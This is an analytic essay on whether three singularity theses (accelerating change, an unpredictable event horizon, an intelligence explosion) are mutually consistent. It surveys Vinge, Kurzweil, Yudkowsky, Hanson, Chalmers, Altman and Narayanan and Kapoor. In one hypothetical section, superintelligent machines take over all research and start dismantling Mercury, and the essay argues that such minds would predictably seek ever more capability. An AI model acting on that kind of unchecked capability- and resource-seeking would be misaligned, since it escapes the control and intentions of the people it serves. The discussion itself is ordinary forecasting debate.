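However, AI systems help with research before they surpass people, so progress may speed up before the forecast date. Suppose that capability doubles every six months and that a forecaster expects AI to pass the human level after eight more doublings, or four years. If each doubling after the first takes 5 percent less time than the one before, the eight doublings take about 40 months, and the forecast date is less than eight months too late. If the forecaster continues for another 20 doublings, the last date is more than six years too late. Forecasts can therefore be fairly precise up to the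 human level despite some feedback, but not long afterward if the same feedback continues.

The contradiction also disappears if the curve describes only one kind of progress. Suppose chip factories always need two years for each new generation, however clever the designers are. The number of transistors on a chip could then follow its old trend until 2099 while the software running on those chips improved every week. The forecast of transistor counts would be correct, but almost everything people wanted to infer from it would be wrong. This weakens the intelligence explosion claim, though, because chip manufacturing would not move at the speed of transistors.

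### The curve and the horizon

If the future after superhuman minds arrive is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can predict when new technologies will appear in it. The strong claim of accelerating change has no end date, so the "new technologies" it covers seem to include those that superhuman minds will invent. If so, the two claims contradict each other, regardless of how fast progress is.

The Accelerating Change and Event Horizon schools do not conflict over predicting when the first superhuman mind will arrive. A prediction that it will arrive in 2031 is about the work of people and of machines no smarter than people, all of which comes before the horizon. If the Accelerating Change curve ends at that arrival, the two schools are consistent even if nothing beyond the horizon can be predicted. Ending the curve there therefore resolves both of the conflicts that Yudkowsky described in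 2007.

The event horizon school could instead weaken its claim by dropping the word "absolutely". Astronomers expect a total solar eclipse on 14 September 2099. If the strong claim is literally true and superhuman minds exist by then, astronomers cannot know that the eclipse will happen, because one of those minds might have moved the Moon. Bostrom's exception for physics would allow the eclipse prediction but not the forecast about chips, so the school would still have to decide which predictions to allow.

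### The horizon and the explosion

The Event Horizon school holds that nobody can predict anything after smarter-than-human intelligence arrives. Claiming that a rapid ascent to superintelligence will follow is such a prediction, so the two claims contradict each other. Yudkowsky's essay does not make this argument.

Strictly speaking, though, both claims could be true. Suppose the number of fish in the Atlantic at noon today was odd. Then "the number was odd" and "nobody can know whether it was odd" are both true, but nobody could have good grounds for believing both. Similarly, machines might surge to superintelligence even though nobody could have foreseen it. The claims conflict when someone has good reason to expect the surge, because that person can predict something about a future that is supposed to be absolutely unpredictable. Anyone who argues for an intelligence explosion claims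 to have such a reason.

Someone who believes in the absolute horizon cannot consistently deny the intelligence explosion either, because "there will be no rapid ascent" is also a prediction about the world after the arrival. To be consistent, they must have no opinion on whether the explosion will happen.

The natural solution is to apply the event horizon only to what superhuman minds will do, not to how capable they will become, since people can predict a chess program's strength without predicting its moves. This works only if people can still predict some of those minds' actions, because designing a smarter successor is itself an action.

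Chalmers assumes that a system able to do something will do it if it is sufficiently motivated and the circumstances are reasonably favourable. This suggests two ways to complete the solution. Believers in the explosion can claim only that superhuman minds would be able to bring about a rapid ascent, and leave open whether they would want to. Or they can argue that such minds would want to, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. We then can't predict their particular aims and actions beyond the horizon, but we can predict that they will want to become more capable. The second version is more useful because it still predicts superintelligence, not just its possibility.

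### Eight ways to accept or reject the strong claims

The table is for the case where a smarter-than-human mind arrives at some point, and the claims apply without limits of scope. Accelerating change means that today's curves, with today's doubling times, predict when new technologies will appear, both before and after that mind arrives. The event horizon means that people can predict nothing about the world after the arrival, and the intelligence explosion means that progress will then far outrun today's curves. "Yes" means that someone accepts a claim on good grounds, and "no" means that they disbelieve it or have no opinion.

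| Accelerating change | Event horizon | Intelligence explosion | Consistent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Every pair conflicts |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | It dates technologies that nobody can foresee |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Progress cannot both keep its old pace and far outrun it |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | The ascent is a prediction |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | The old curves continue |
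| No | Yes | No | Yes | But only with no opinion about the ascent |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | People can foresee an ascent that breaks the old curves |
| No | No | No | Yes | Many futures fit, including slow and uneven progress |

On this reading, each strong claim contradicts the other two, so Yudkowsky was right about all three pairs, including the one he did not argue for. This result depends on giving every claim the widest possible scope.

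### One future with all three

With the limits described above, the claims become:

- Until the arrival, capability follows a smooth curve that allows people to date the arrival.
- After the arrival, minds that improve minds rapidly produce superintelligence.
- People living before the arrival can foresee that these minds will seek more capability, but not what else they will want or do.

Suppose that by 2027 AI capability has doubled every six months for several years, and forecasters who extend the curve expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in early 2031. Until then, people choose which experiments to run, which keeps the pace steady. The forecast comes true in March 2031, and machines take over all the research. Their first doubling takes 26 weeks. Each one after that takes half as long as the one before, until the doubling time reaches a week, the shortest time in which the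 machines can build and test a new design. Capability has risen 32-fold after 50 weeks, about a thousandfold after 55, and about a millionfold after 65. At the old pace, a millionfold improvement would have taken ten years.

In one hypothetical case, superintelligent machines start taking Mercury apart in the summer of 2032 and building something out of it. A few people predicted in the 2020s that such machines would want matter and energy, so the use of a planet does not surprise them. But nobody foresaw what the machines would build, and nobody can say what it is for.

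All three limited claims are true in this story, and one such possible situation is enough to prove that they are consistent. A consistent story can still be very unlikely. For example, a fair coin could land heads a hundred times in a row.

One reason to doubt this story is that it assumes AI barely speeds up research until March 2031 and then takes it over completely. The real change looks more gradual. METR thinks Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast by autumn 2026. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, although AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people. If progress accelerates years before the arrival, people who extrapolate from the old trend will predict too late a date.

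Someone who finds each limited claim fairly plausible should still be less confident that all three are true. Suppose a person gives the dated forecast a 60 percent chance of being right, the explosion 50 percent and the limited horizon 70 percent. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 21 percent. If they are not, it could be anywhere from zero to 50 percent.

### Where the main writers stand

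Vinge comes closest to accepting all three limited claims. He used the hardware trend to estimate when superhuman intelligence would arrive, expected a runaway afterward, and thought people could see very little beyond it. But he still made specific guesses about the future, so he never quite treated it as absolutely unpredictable. In his 1993 essay, he expected that the post-human world would still have jobs for machines of roughly human ability, often as components of larger minds. Some might only process digital signals, and these would be "more like whales than humans".

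Kurzweil accepts accelerating change without an end date. In his 2005 book, he writes that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. That requires the rate to keep doubling every ten years for seven decades after 2029, when he expects machines to reach the human level. This forecast is very close to the one Yudkowsky attacked in his 2007 essay.

To be consistent, Kurzweil has to reject the other two strong claims, and he mostly does. He expects self-improving machines to continue the existing curve, and he thinks people can have "meaningful insights" into a civilization far more intelligent than their own. He grants that growth will eventually seem to rupture human history, but only to people who have not enhanced themselves. Oddly, the book's section explaining exponential growth opens with a quotation that combines the intelligence explosion with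 the event horizon. In it, the futurist Michael Anissimov expected recursive self-improvement to cause a "fundamental discontinuity" that he could not begin to predict.

By 2008 Yudkowsky accepted only the intelligence explosion. He had rejected fixed doubling times and had used his airport example to answer the Deep Blue argument. His 1996 essay was harder to make consistent because it included both a runaway and an event horizon.

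Hanson accepts none of the three strong claims. He expects growth to depart from its old doubling time, thinks the future is hard but not impossible to predict, and doubts that an AI improving itself would set off runaway growth in its intelligence. Yet he has forecast a world economy that doubles every month or faster, so someone can reject all three claims and still expect very rapid change.

Chalmers accepts a slower intelligence explosion, allowing decades for each step. He separates three senses of the word "singularity". The loose sense, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, combines accelerating change with the event horizon. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence become infinite. He prefers what he calls the core sense, Good's feedback loop, whether or not it leads to infinite speed or intelligence. He puts the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat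 over one half, without relying on a hardware curve. Much of his paper discusses how to bring about a good outcome, which, as Bostrom pointed out, would make little sense if the future were absolutely unpredictable.

### Altman's gentle singularity

In his short June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman used the vocabulary of all three schools. He wrote that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and said that progress follows "one smooth curve".

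Vinge's school uses the term because nobody outside a black hole can see past its event horizon. Altman seems to use it because nobody who crosses the horizon can come back. Someone falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special when crossing the horizon, which fits his view that living through the singularity will feel "impressive but manageable".

Altman treats life after the singularity as at least partly predictable. He expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026 and thought that robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have confirmed the first forecast, and the second is still open. He also predicts that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He comes closest to Vinge when he says that it is hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035.

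Altman describes a loop in which researchers use AI to do AI research faster, which he distinguishes from a system that rewrites its own code without help. He adds that if people could do a decade's research in a year or a month, the rate of progress would obviously be very different. Fortune (2025) reported that he had written of an event horizon "at which AI begins to improve itself", but Altman did not define it that way. That definition comes from the intelligence explosion school.

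Altman's remark that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" fits badly with the possibility that a decade's research will start to take a year. The remark is true of an exponential with a constant doubling time. If a quantity doubles every year, then at any point on the curve the next ten years will add 1,023 times its present level, while the last ten added slightly less than its present level. But if research speeds up that much, the doubling time will probably fall a great deal. The curve could still be smooth, but it would no longer be the same exponential. Altman's essay is consistent if "smooth" means only that progress makes no sudden jump.

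In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz objects that things will not turn out fine by default. This is a separate dispute, because none of the three strong claims implies a good or bad outcome.

### A horizon without superhuman minds

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies need time to turn new methods into products and people need time to adopt them. They reject a fast takeoff and consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

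"AI as Normal Technology" accepts none of the schools' strong claims, but it also has a horizon past which it does not try to predict. It describes a world with much more advanced AI than today's and says that what comes after is unknown. It argues that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. This horizon therefore depends on how far ahead people look and does not require smarter-than-human intelligence.

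Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), distinguishes technology from its social effects. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay about what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but say his predictions about its social effects generally pointed in the wrong direction, which he conceded. One forecaster's record is not much evidence, but it shows that a technical trend can be smooth while society remains unpredictable, even without superhuman minds.

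They also think that human forecasters may already be close to the limit of what anyone could predict about events such as elections. If so, a superhuman mind could not predict such events much better than people do, and the event horizon would depend less on intelligence than the Deep Blue argument suggests. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports a statistical tie between the best AI systems and professional forecasters on a broader set of questions, so it may soon be possible to test that prediction.

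*AI is not normal technology* replies that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if the technology is not normal. This is a reasonable objection, because even a sector that doubles every month makes little difference to the economy while it is small. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need more than gradual effects to show that AI is normal. Their other argument is that even an AI that improved itself would not become superintelligent, because the obstacles lie outside the technology and a better technical design cannot remove them.

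They have since taken the possibility more seriously. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. The same kind of limit reconciles accelerating change with the intelligence explosion. With that condition, the framework covers only the period before an explosion, so it cannot contradict a claim about what follows. Narayanan still disputes that claim separately, because he expects the external obstacles to remain.

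### A conflict, a package or separate theses

Yudkowsky is right that the strong claims conflict when nothing limits their scope. Recognizing the conflict also exposes real mistakes, such as extending Moore's Law to 2099 without a good reason why superhuman engineers would work only as fast as human ones. But most of the writers above do not hold two of the claims in their unlimited form.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a view that combines such claims, which it calls the superintelligence perspective. Many people in AI and AI safety share this view. They expect that AI will automate AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterward, with each step leading naturally to the next. But Williams points out that each claim combines a direction with a speed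 and a scale. A person can agree that AI will increasingly automate AI research but doubt that this will happen within a few years, just as one can accept a school's core claim and reject its strong one.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor defend a different combination of claims. They warn that mixing their worldview with that of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence, may produce "an internally inconsistent hodgepodge". The warning is reasonable, because people who borrow conclusions from both sides can easily miss that the arguments rest on opposite assumptions. But they also say that their economic and safety arguments overlap so little that a reader can coherently accept either set without the other.

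A year later, the same two authors and a third published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which uses a chart with two separate axes. One axis is how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other is how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. The three authors take both very seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote.

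Judging the theses separately makes more sense, because evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan lists things that people tend to equate: delegating tasks to AI, automating tasks, automating whole processes, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. His example is software engineering. At many companies AI now writes nearly all the code, but he says they ship products only moderately faster. Anthropic's figures show a similar gap between the growth in code and the pace of model improvement.

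The theses can be judged separately, but confidence in one can affect confidence in another. If superintelligence arrives thirty years after the first superhuman AI, people can study each generation before the next one arrives, and their predictions may keep improving. If it arrives after fifteen months, as in the Mercury story, they will have almost no time to learn. Someone who becomes more confident that superintelligence will follow quickly should therefore also become more confident that people will be unable to predict far beyond its arrival.
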